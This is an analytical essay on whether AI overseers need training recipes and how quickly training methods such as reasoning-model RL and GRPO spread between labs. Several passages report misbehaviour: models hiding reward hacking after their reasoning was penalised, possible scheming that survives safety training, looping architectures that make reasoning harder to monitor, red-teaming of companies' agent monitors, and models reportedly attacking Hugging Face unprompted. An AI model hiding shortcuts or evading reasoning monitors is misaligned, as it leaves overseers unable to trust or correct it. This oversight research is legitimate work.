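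The evidence from AI is much thinner. Tacit skill may matter in keeping a training run going on many thousands of chips, judging which data to throw out, and guessing which small experiments will still work at full size. In *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2025) thinks that many frontier models come from semi-isolated teams, each responsible for the architecture, the pretraining data, the engineering or the post-training. He suspects that this division holds progress back, because one team's best choice often depends on what another is doing. For example, the best way to filter the data may depend on which behaviours the post-training team wants to bring out. If he is right, few people even inside a company know how all the parts fit together, and a rival could not learn this from any one team's files.

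But software is easier to copy than a laser. The code and settings for a training run specify nearly everything the machines will do, while a laser's circuit diagram leaves out the length of a wire. So written methods, such as those published with OLMo and Marin, probably convey more of the necessary knowledge in AI than they did in laser-building or bomb-making. Tacit skill should matter most in developing the next model, when there are no instructions yet and somebody has to decide what to try.

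### What can leak through a report

If the tacit part is large and lasting, though, that would explain how a company could stay ahead for years while its written methods kept getting out. It would also weaken the case for hiding those methods from an overseer. Know-how that nobody can write down cannot leak through a report, and the less a rival can do with a document, the less the developer loses if it gets out. If a company tells investors that nobody could copy its work even with instructions, its regulator therefore has a good reason to ask for those instructions.

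One answer is that a rival could combine the document with a few skilled recruits. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, the Berkeley group that invented the machine had already published many papers about it. Dennis says that Tuve brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure that his would work. Papers can be of little use until someone with the right skills applies them. But skilled people were what was scarce, and an overseer's report cannot supply them. AI researchers change employers often, and a recruit who brings the skill will also remember many of the methods.

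Britain's atomic bomb project is a rough test of how much it helps to have both a design to copy and people who worked on the original. Several British scientists, including Klaus Fuchs, had worked on the American bomb, and Britain began by trying to copy it. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, this took longer than the Manhattan Project. A rival AI company would probably do better, because it already has data centres and trained staff, while Britain had to create much of a nuclear industry.

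The case for protecting recipes is strongest for a company that guards its secrets well. At RAND's fourth level of protection, no single employee should be able to reach a complete set of insights, so a rival would get only a fragment from each person it hired. An overseer's copy of the full recipe might then be one of the few places that held all the fragments. A developer that has actually divided its work this way has a fair reason to refuse to put everything into one document, but less reason to refuse to explain the parts separately to different people.

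An inspector who works on site at the company learns more than someone who reads a report, and some of this knowledge is tacit, which is the reason for visiting. Collins found that visits worked where papers had failed, but that many visits failed too. Visitors missed crucial details even when their hosts hid nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory needed his previous experience to notice that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer. So the inspectors most likely to pick up a developer's know-how are those who have done similar work and could return to it afterwards. If such an inspector later joined a competitor, the know-how would go with them, even if the inspection report had stayed secret.

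The laser laboratories were good at limiting what visitors learned. Nobody reported being refused a visit, but some hosts showed only part of the equipment, and others answered every question but volunteered nothing. One scientist told Collins that he had always told the truth, but not the whole truth. Answering only what is asked works because visitors don't know which details to ask about. METR had a similar problem when it questioned AI companies. So anyone who depends on a company's cooperation, whether to oversee it or to imitate it, may learn less than either side expects.

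A more awkward problem is that much tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been. The Russians could have explained the grease on the thread in one sentence if anyone had thought to ask. A diligent overseer will ask why the engineers dropped a dataset, or how they knew that a run was going wrong, and somebody has to write down the answer. Good questions can therefore turn know-how that was safe in people's heads into text that can leak. Builders also write more down as they learn what matters, even without overseers. By the time Collins published his study, one article on the TEA laser gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, though one American team still began by phoning its authors. Over time, know-how can also be built into equipment that anyone can buy. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that at first worked only for technicians with "golden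 hands" but that laboratories now do with a machine.

The best reason for keeping a recipe from overseers is therefore that it may contain a small secret that rivals have not found. Such a secret might fill a few lines of a long document, and a developer could black out those lines and hand over the rest. But with a small secret, a rival may learn a lot just from hearing that something works. The first TEA laser was very simple in retrospect, but its Canadian inventors built it despite assurances that the principle could not work. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind them with a more complicated version, and apparently never thought of the simple one. Most British scientists learned that such a laser existed from a short note in *New Scientist*. They still needed visits and phone calls to build one, but they now knew it was worth trying. A developer that blacked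 out its method but left in a sentence about how much computation it had saved would give its rivals the same kind of help.

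## The case that overseers seldom need the recipe

A third view is that overseers would seldom learn anything important from a training recipe, although the arguments for openness and for secrecy both assume they would. To judge whether a model is dangerous, an overseer mainly needs to know how it did on tests, what has gone wrong in use, how the company uses it internally and what safeguards surround it. A company can explain all of this without explaining how it trained the model. On this view, it hardly matters how fast training methods spread, because companies can keep them secret and still let overseers do their job.

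Much of an evaluator's work fits this description. METR's published list of 2026 projects includes pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. They found new weaknesses in both. Someone testing a monitoring system this way needs access to it, but has little use for the proportions of web text and code in the model's training data.

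Overseers seldom need the recipe to investigate accidents, either. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, quotes a policy specialist who says that one of the only ways to find out what happened was to read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write down as they work. The investigators needed these records rather than OpenAI's training methods.

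A commenter in an online debate about transparency argued that governments don't need OpenAI's "secret sauce". Officials would mostly want forecasts and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and a leak of either would do a company little commercial harm. The commenter thought the main drawback for companies was that well-informed officials would be more likely to regulate them. That may be a reason for a company to withhold information, but it is unrelated to competition.

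### Why the details might not matter

Shlegeris makes the most developed case for this view. He thinks none of the publicly known changes in architecture since GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, matter for understanding alignment. More generally, he thinks most of what people know about misalignment doesn't depend on numerical settings, the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm or the architecture, at least among the transformer-like designs in use when he wrote. A plausible reason is that if deceiving the grader earns a higher grade, training will tend to strengthen deception, whichever algorithm turns the grades into new weights.

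He also points out that outsiders can learn much of what they might want to know about reinforcement learning from open-weight models. The developers of these models keep some things secret, such as the data mix, but he doesn't think this matters much.

His claim about architecture covers only the changes that became public, so it can't rule out an important one that stayed secret. He also lists three algorithmic discoveries that did matter for safety:

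- Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a computing budget between a bigger network and more training text, before DeepMind published them.
- OpenAI's staff probably knew well before outsiders that simply doing more reinforcement learning on long tasks would not bring enormous gains in ability.
- OpenAI was at first secretive about using reinforcement learning to train models that reason in writing.

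Shlegeris thinks outsiders now know most of what matters for safety about all three discoveries, and he doesn't expect many more like them. But each discovery was about how to make models more capable or how to avoid wasting money in the attempt, so rivals would have wanted to know about it at least as much as any overseer did.

### The exceptions

Shlegeris thinks the most important thing insiders know that he doesn't is how companies do safety training. One example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. An overseer can read Anthropic's published constitution to learn what character the company wants Claude to have, but the public knows very little about how any frontier company trains a character into a model.

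He also thinks it might matter a good deal how companies combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable. His concern is scheming, in which a model behaves well only to protect aims its developer would reject. If a company trains a model on difficult tasks first, the model may pick up bad aims, and later safety training might remove them or might only teach the model to hide them. If the company teaches good behaviour first, the later training on difficult tasks might wear it away. An overseer who knew the order would know which failure to test for.

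Some company employees have told Shlegeris that seeing how their employers trained models moderately changed their minds about the risk of misalignment. Others said it made no great difference. This is hearsay from a few people, but it suggests that the details can matter to someone who knows the subject well.

Tests can show that a model has a bad trait without showing where the trait came from. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause. Shlegeris is one of its seven authors, but the paper attributes its broader judgements only to the Apollo authors. An overseer using such a method would presumably need records from the training run, because a finished model shows only the result.

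As a last exception, Shlegeris would like to know how much training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning, even when a company grades only the final answers. The same network produces both, so a habit it learns in its answers, such as never mentioning a certain subject, may carry over to its reasoning. Though small, this exception matters because overseers who do without the recipe rely heavily on that reasoning, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did.

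### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally put this kind of pressure on a model. Developers often penalise a model for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high grade without doing the task properly. In this run, Google also applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

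Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a short passage, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

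Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have concluded that it was cheating much less. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, and the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though it comes from one small run and one comparison. The run was not part of any model Google released.

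An overseer could have found part of this without knowing anything about the training. By checking the finished model's solutions for shortcuts and comparing them with its reasoning, a tester could have arrived at the 36.4%. But that number alone doesn't reveal whether the model had always been so quiet or had learned to be, and the remedy depends on the answer. To find the cause, an overseer needed four things:

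- the fact that Google penalised shortcuts in this run
- the fact that the penalty also applied to the reasoning
- samples of reasoning and solutions from early and late in the run
- a similar run without the mistake, for comparison

The overseer did not need the size of the network, the data mix, the learning algorithm or the amount of computation. A rival would have learned almost nothing from the first two facts, except to avoid the same mistake, and Google published them itself. The samples are more sensitive because they would reveal some of the training tasks, which are expensive to make, and a rival could use the reasoning for distillation. But Google could have let the overseer read the samples on its premises, or counted the silent shortcuts itself and let the overseer check a few.

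The harder problem is that this was an accident, so if an overseer had asked Google whether any penalty applied to the reasoning, an employee who didn't know about the mistake could honestly have said no. METR came across a similar problem when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk. Its follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make written reasoning harder to monitor.

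A company's careful answer can also leave things out. In 2025 OpenAI assured METR that there had been no direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. Critics replied that a company could truthfully say this while using a safety technique whose side effects on the reasoning nobody had studied. An overseer is therefore better off seeing what the grader received, even if the company blacks out the tasks and leaves only labels such as "reasoning" and "answer". This reveals only a small piece of the recipe, which a rival could do little with.

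### When the architecture matters

In early September 2026, a few months after Shlegeris played down changes in architecture, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming model would make less of its reasoning visible. The technique is called recurrent depth, or looping. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in a single step, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in before continuing. A looped model runs its work through some of its layers several times before it writes anything. This can save much computation, but more of the reasoning then happens where nobody can read it.

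Shlegeris was "extremely worried", according to *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He wasn't sure that Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but thought that many more loops would make written reasoning useless for monitoring. His earlier claim covered only the architectures then in use, and he had allowed that an important secret might turn up later, so his worry doesn't quite contradict it. Still, it means that an overseer can't safely treat architecture as irrelevant.

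OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computation depth of current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Computation depth is the longest chain of steps that a model must carry out in sequence. Disclosing this ratio is useful because it helps overseers bound how much hidden reasoning a model can do in one step, and it doesn't show rivals how to build the loops. The public can't work out the actual depth without knowing GPT-4's architecture, but an overseer could ask for the figure in confidence. That figure would also be more informative than the plain "no" that four companies gave METR about unreadable reasoning, because looping is a matter of degree.

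People still disagree about whether looping has made Astra harder to monitor. Sebastian Raschka doubts it in a blog article, which appears in Chinese in Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, but Raschka sees no evidence that looping is the cause. He thinks a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so needs to write out less of its reasoning.

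In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing anything down when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning shows. The study uses both abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. It suggests that an overseer who wants to know whether the next model will be harder to monitor should ask about pretraining, architecture and reinforcement learning, as well as the last model's test results.

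Companies could provide some of the answers without giving up much. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants every frontier developer to publish how its models' skill at predicting text relates to the length of the tasks they can do without written reasoning. OpenAI has already done so.

### Which training facts rivals would want

Some facts about training are useful to overseers and nearly worthless to competitors:

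- whether any grader or penalty had access to the model's written reasoning, in which runs, and whether by design or by mistake
- whether safety training came before, during or after the main reinforcement learning
- an upper limit on the model's computation depth
- how the ability to reason without writing has changed from one model to the next
- which kinds of cheating the developer noticed during training, and whether it penalised them

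Other facts are useful to both:

- how the developer does character training, including the examples and the way it grades them
- how it mixes safety training with reinforcement learning in practice, including the proportions, tasks and graders
- how a new architecture works, such as which layers a looped model repeats, how many times, and how the developer trains it
- what the developer has learned about which kinds of training bring large gains in ability and which do not

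The first list often covers whether a company did something, and the second how it did it. An overseer can do much of its work with the first list, especially if it can check the answers. But to learn why a model behaves badly, or what the next one will be like, it will sometimes need an item from the second. How fast methods spread does matter for those items. Rivals had a head start on looping. Raschka traces the idea to a 2018 paper, and Yicai reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already discussing similar techniques when the news about Astra broke.

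## How fast training methods have spread, and by what routes

Critics and defenders of secrecy disagree about how quickly rivals obtain a training method, and neither side has good data. The diffusion lag, the time between one developer's first use of a method and its use by rivals, is hard to measure because companies rarely publish when they started using a method. For a few methods, though, press reports, release announcements and papers give usable dates. The best documented case is the reasoning model, because a boardroom crisis led newspapers to report an early hint of the secret.

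### Before and after the release of o1

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several researchers had earlier sent the board a letter about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. One source told Reuters that OpenAI had acknowledged a project called Q* in a message to staff. The source also said the new model needed vast computing resources and could solve certain math problems, but only at the level of grade-school students. Reuters could not see the letter or check what the model could do.

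A rival reading the news therefore had a name, a subject and a sign that people inside OpenAI were excited. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* later reported that a team called MathGen had been teaching OpenAI's models to solve high-school maths competitions. In 2023 OpenAI combined a language model with reinforcement learning and test-time computation, or giving a model extra time and computing power to work through a problem and check its steps. None of the three techniques was new, but OpenAI had found a combination that worked.

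OpenAI released a first version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, nearly ten months after the Reuters story. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gave results on AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. The company's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the problems on average, and the full o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. OpenAI wrote that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught the model to think productively, and it published two charts showing that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think.

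OpenAI disclosed almost nothing else about o1. It hid the model's raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary instead, listing "competitive advantage" among its reasons. On the day of the release, Willison (2024) quoted Jason Wei, one of o1's developers, who marvelled at how well the small version did on AIME but added, "Obviously I cannot spill the secret".

DeepSeek showed a reasoning model of its own only a little over two months after OpenAI released o1-preview. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that a smaller preview of R1 came out in November 2024. DeepSeek released the full model in January 2025, along with its weights and a paper on how it was trained.

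The secret therefore lasted at least ten months while outsiders had only rumours, and between two and four months once they could use the product. Ten months is a minimum because the breakthrough must have come before the news story about it. A company largely chooses how long to keep a finished method in-house, and competition has been pushing companies to wait less. Buck Shlegeris observed in May 2026 that they now tended to release models soon after training and testing them. Anthropic was holding back a model called Mythos at the time, but it still published test results a month after its staff began using the model. How long a rival needs after the release depends on what the rival already knows.

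### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek's method is simple enough to explain in a page, which helps explain how fast it spread. As the company describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it gave a pretrained model maths, coding and logic problems with checkable answers, without showing it how to reason. A program compared the model's final answers to maths problems with the correct ones, and ran its code against a set of tests. The model earned rewards for being correct and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the proper places.

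The algorithm that turned rewards into new weights is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer then got a score that depended on how it compared with the other 15:

score = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets four out of 16 right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones. If only one of the 16 is right, it scores about +3.9, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A developer therefore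 needs a large set of problems that the model can solve some of the time, and DeepSeek did not publish its set.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm that DeepSeek could have used, usually needs a second network to predict how well the model should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a good deal of computation. It still limits how far a single update can push the model towards or away from an answer. It also penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

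DeepSeek ran this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each to produce R1-Zero. The model's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, ending slightly above the figure OpenAI had reported for o1. Its answers grew longer, and it started to check its own work and try other approaches. Its output was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought.

To make a usable product, DeepSeek added several stages. It first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning with a small bonus for keeping to one language. Next it fine-tuned the model on selected answers, together with material on writing and other general tasks. A last round of reinforcement learning mixed checkable problems with general requests, and other models graded the answers to those requests for helpfulness and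 harmlessness. DeepSeek used these grades only in the final 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because it had found that the model could learn to exploit the grader if trained this way for longer.

The recipe thus has a core that can be described in a few sentences, along with many smaller decisions like this last one. Other laboratories began copying the core almost immediately.

### Copies within weeks

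DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, and the first reproduction of its training method followed within days. The suggested citation for *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is dated 24 January. The Berkeley team applied R1-Zero's method to small open-weight models, one of which had three billion parameters, and trained them to play a number puzzle from the television game show *Countdown*. They reproduced only the improvement of one skill through reinforcement learning, though The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* described the result as a copy of DeepSeek's chatbot for less than $30. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the model it started from.

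*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, May 2025) reviewed the more ambitious copies that followed. DeepSeek had named its algorithm and described its rewards, but had not released its training data or its settings for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Other teams assembled their own problems, found settings by trial and error, and modified GRPO and PPO. According to the survey, they reached comparable performance.

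Many of these projects took the shortcut of training on R1's own reasoning. One of them, Light-R1, collected a million maths problems, kept those a small model usually failed, had R1 solve them and retained the correct solutions. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on these solutions scored 73.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had made in a similar way. Scores like these can be inflated if test questions are in the training data, and Zhang and colleagues found that only two of the projects they examined mentioned guarding against this. Light-R1 was one of the two, so its result is probably sound. But this shortcut depends on R1, and would not have been available if DeepSeek had kept both the model and the method to itself.

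The projects that repeated the reinforcement learning are better evidence about recipes. The teams had the idea, the algorithm and proof that the two worked together, and they filled in the rest within about three months. DeepSeek supplied more technical detail in the revised version of the paper that Nature published in September 2025, but the copies already existed by then. So withholding details gave DeepSeek little protection, at least against people building smaller models.

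### How DeepSeek got there

Four months is short enough to make people suspect a leak. Fortune's *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor* (2025) covered the allegation that DeepSeek had relied on distillation from OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprinted Nature news article, reports that DeepSeek told the paper's referees R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had inevitably been trained on some AI-written text from the web. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, couldn't be completely sure, but he thought the replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe probably worked well enough without such help. OpenAI had also hidden o1's raw reasoning, which would have been the most useful thing to copy.

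The evidence for independent discovery is stronger. Mark Chen, whom OpenAI lists among the leaders of the o1 project, publicly congratulated DeepSeek in January 2025 and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He had little reason to flatter a competitor that was embarrassing his company, although he was judging from DeepSeek's paper, not its internal records. The dates support his claim, since DeepSeek published the training method GRPO in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could try o1.

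The general idea was older still. *Here's something that confuses me about o1/o3*, an online post, calls it obvious, describes countless discussions of it in 2022 and 2023, and asks why no competitor had tried it at a decent scale. One reason may be that it looked less obvious to the people who had to pay for it. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown, who helped to create o1, recalls that the direction seemed promising but the path was never clear. The researchers had to persuade OpenAI's management to give them staff and chips, and they did it by showing results, which a rival's researchers would have lacked when making the same case.

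OpenAI's release of o1 on 12 September 2024 showed every competitor that reinforcement learning on written reasoning worked, that it gave large gains in mathematics and coding, and that the gains continued with more computation. The release seems to have prompted competitors to act when earlier rumours had not. They had been able to read about Q* in the newspapers for ten months, and none had released anything comparable, but DeepSeek did so within about ten weeks of seeing o1. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the technique, which is hearsay but fits this timing.

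Most likely, DeepSeek already had most of the techniques it needed and learned from o1 which of them were worth a large training run. If so, OpenAI could have delayed DeepSeek only by not releasing o1; protecting its documents better would have made no difference. The most valuable fact would then have been one that OpenAI could put in a chart, so an overseer's report that included the two charts in early 2024 could have saved a rival months, even with every technical detail blacked out.

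### Three older cases

Reasoning models are one case, and a rather favourable one for the diffusion argument. The others with usable dates are more mixed.

| Case | Inside the developer | Made public | Matched elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Some months before the paper | May 2020 | Models of similar size in 2021, downloadable weights in May 2022 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | Some time before the paper | March 2022 | OpenAI and Anthropic already knew |
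| GPT-4 | Pretraining finished around August 2022 | March 2023 | Closed models by March 2024, open weights in July 2024 |
| Reasoning models | November 2023 at the latest | September 2024 | Preview in November 2024, R1 in January 2025 |

Open-weight models took longest to match GPT-3, although its recipe was the least secret. OpenAI had published the architecture and the make-up of the training data, but other groups lacked the computing power and the engineers who knew how to keep so large a training run going. EleutherAI's volunteers tried to replicate GPT-3 on chips lent by a cloud company and reached 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Academics relied on a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, another open model. OpenAI had also not released its training software, and much of the field came to use code that Nvidia released to do the same job.

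Meta, which had the money and the people, was the first to offer the weights of a model as large as GPT-3, two years after the GPT-3 paper. Its team built that model, OPT-175B, in about 78 days, so most of the two years passed before Meta started. A lag can be long because a method is hard to find or because rivals haven't yet decided that it is worth the cost. The GPT-3 paper helped persuade them by showing how much a language model could improve simply by getting bigger.

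Making models bigger turned out to be only half the answer, because they also needed more training data. Google DeepMind trained more than 400 models to work out the Chinchilla scaling laws. In *Chinchilla scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues summarise the rule as doubling the number of training tokens whenever the size of the model doubles. DeepMind followed it for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Since the computation needed grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, OpenAI could have used the same amount to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which would have been better and cheaper to run.

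This is the kind of secret Dario Amodei had in mind, a simple rule worth a great deal of money. Yet Shlegeris pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic already had it when DeepMind published. *Is the scaling race finally on*, an online commentary on the paper, remarked that OpenAI's decisions over the previous year or so already matched the paper's results, because the company had stopped simply making its models larger. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for that. It isn't known how OpenAI and Anthropic learned the rule, but both had good reason to run similar experiments, since each was about to spend a fortune on training.

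So while DeepMind kept the result private, it was withholding it mainly from people who weren't its competitors. Shlegeris thinks the result would have helped outsiders predict AI progress. Publication also let outsiders check it. Besiroglu and colleagues repeated one of DeepMind's three methods for estimating the rule, found problems with the published numbers, and produced new ones that agreed better with the other two methods.

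GPT-4 is the strongest example for defenders of secrecy. Shlegeris estimates that OpenAI finished pretraining it about seven months before its release, and OpenAI then published almost nothing about how it was made. Anthropic had a model of the same class, Claude 3 Opus, a year after GPT-4's release. Meta's Llama 3.1, the first open-weight model clearly in that class, came out sixteen months after GPT-4. Counting from the end of pretraining, OpenAI's lead over open-weight models was nearly two years.

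Those figures measure the capability gap, or how long rivals needed to match GPT-4's results, and are only a rough guide to the diffusion lag. Training such a model was very expensive, so some of the delay may have had little to do with secrecy, as was the case with Meta's delay in matching GPT-3. OpenAI has never published how it trained GPT-4, so outsiders cannot tell whether competitors rediscovered its methods or found different ones that worked as well.

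### What happened to DeepSeek's methods

A method is much easier to trace from one laboratory to the next when its developer publishes it. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American in September 2025 that almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have been inspired in some way by R1. Tunstall added that researchers were applying R1's methods to existing models and trying to extend them beyond mathematics and code.

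Large companies adopted these methods, as did academics. Alibaba used GRPO to train its Qwen3 models to reason, according to its technical report from May 2025. Qwen3 came out more than a year after DeepSeek first published GRPO, but only a few months after R1 had shown how well it could work. In February 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5, which was built around a way of processing long texts with less computation that DeepSeek had described about five months earlier, in September 2025.

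DeepSeek chose to share all of these methods. Even with a paper and weights, a large developer may need several months to build a new method into its next model, so a rival that gets only a leaked summary should need longer. The record is also skewed, because most of the companies that report using DeepSeek's ideas also publish their own. OpenAI or Google could have adopted GRPO the week R1 came out without anyone outside noticing.

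### People who change employers

Sebastian Raschka thought that no company could keep a technique to itself, mainly because researchers change jobs so often. California law makes this easy for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all have their headquarters there. Employers elsewhere often have staff agree not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving, but Human Resources Director's *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit* (2026) explains that these non-compete agreements are broadly unenforceable in California. A researcher may leave for a direct competitor but may not take proprietary information, a distinction that the article calls easy to state and difficult to enforce. For example, a researcher who has spent two years learning that an approach fails is unlikely to propose it again at the next company, regardless of the terms of their contract.

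AI companies competed unusually hard for such researchers in 2025. OpenAI's website names 21 foundational contributors to o1, which probably helped recruiters identify them. TechCrunch reports that Mark Zuckerberg hired five o1 researchers for Meta's new superintelligence unit, with some pay packages above $100 million, and that one of them, Shengjia Zhao, became the unit's chief scientist. By December, OpenAI was coping with "constant recruiting raids", according to the description of Core Memory Podcast's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025).

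Outsiders can't tell how much of those sums was for training secrets. Meta made its offers in mid-2025, when anyone could download DeepSeek's paper on reasoning models for free, so it must have been paying for something the paper didn't contain. That could have been the researchers' skill, their knowledge of what OpenAI had tried since the paper came out, or their absence from OpenAI. Of these, only the knowledge of what OpenAI had tried is a training secret.

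Ilya Sutskever, one of the 21 on the o1 team, left OpenAI in May 2024, four months before the model's release, and soon started his own company. No competitor released a reasoning model of o1's quality before OpenAI did. One departure proves little, especially since Sutskever's company had no product that could use the idea. Still, if staff movement reliably carried a method to rivals within months, a rival should have released a comparable model by September.

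Rumours spread between companies more easily than staff move between them. Shlegeris says that some AI companies are pretty good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and that he often hears news of one company from friends at another. But he thinks that relatively little has been common knowledge across the leading companies without also being public. Companies seem to learn from rumours that a rival has something much more easily than they learn how it works or whether it is worth a billion dollars.

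Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that companies increasingly sue when they think a departing employee took too much, because engineers are in such demand and AI technology has few other legal protections. In the most prominent case, Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, accusing it of a "pattern of theft" through former Apple employees who had allegedly emailed themselves internal information. OpenAI has since countersued, alleging that a man copied its documents to his own devices before leaving and then presented its plans to senior staff at Apple, apparently at Apple's request. Human Resources Director puts the number at dozens of documents, while Canadian HR Reporter's *OpenAI trades lawsuit puts spotlight on competitor hiring* (2026) gives a figure of 1,000 files. Apple denies the claims, and the dispute was ongoing at the end of November 2026.

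The case concerns unreleased devices and product plans, so it is not evidence of how training methods spread, but it does illustrate what a company can hope to prove. Copied files leave a trace that lawyers can find, but a researcher who remembers a formula as short as GRPO's and writes it on a whiteboard at the next job leaves none. Court records would therefore undercount how often methods move between companies, even if every company sued whenever it could.

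### The secrets that nobody can date

*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), by the economist Edwin Mansfield, used data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail what the innovation was and how it worked within about a year. OpenAI's fourteen months with its reasoning method fit this pattern quite well, which suggests that information may leak from AI companies about as fast as it leaked from manufacturers forty years ago.

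The comparison is loose because Mansfield's firms estimated when rivals had the information, and those rivals may still have needed a long time to build anything with it. A year was also a smaller part of a product's life in most of those industries than it is in AI. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every six to eight months, a method that stays secret for fourteen months gives its owner an advantage for about two halvings.

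All of these cases share a more serious weakness, because people can measure how long a method stayed secret only after it has come out. Suppose developers began using ten important methods two years ago. Rivals picked up five of them after 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, and the other five are still secret. The average lag in the known cases is 12 months. But the other five have already stayed secret for 24 months each, so the average for all ten is at least 18 months and could be far higher. The numbers are invented, but leaving the longest-kept secrets out of the sample always makes the average lag look shorter than it is.

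A few unpublished methods will never become public. If a company uses a method for three years and then replaces it with a better one, it has no reason to tell anyone about the old one, and no competitor will bother to look for it. OpenAI's research staff were reportedly ranking about 300 internal projects in late 2025, and the public has heard of only a handful of them.

Start dates are also hard to establish. Outsiders can date Q* to November 2023 only because someone talked to Reuters during a boardroom dispute, and most other methods had no such leak.

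Published papers can also make lags look longer than they are. They would have suggested that DeepMind's rivals learned the Chinchilla rule in March 2022, when the rivals already had it. Companies may well be using one another's methods today without saying so. This probably matters less than the missing secrets, since it can only shorten a lag by months, while a secret that stays hidden can add years, but that is a judgement about things nobody outside the companies has seen. Shlegeris suspects that there are now fewer secrets as important as Chinchilla, and he may be right, but outsiders would be among the last to find out.

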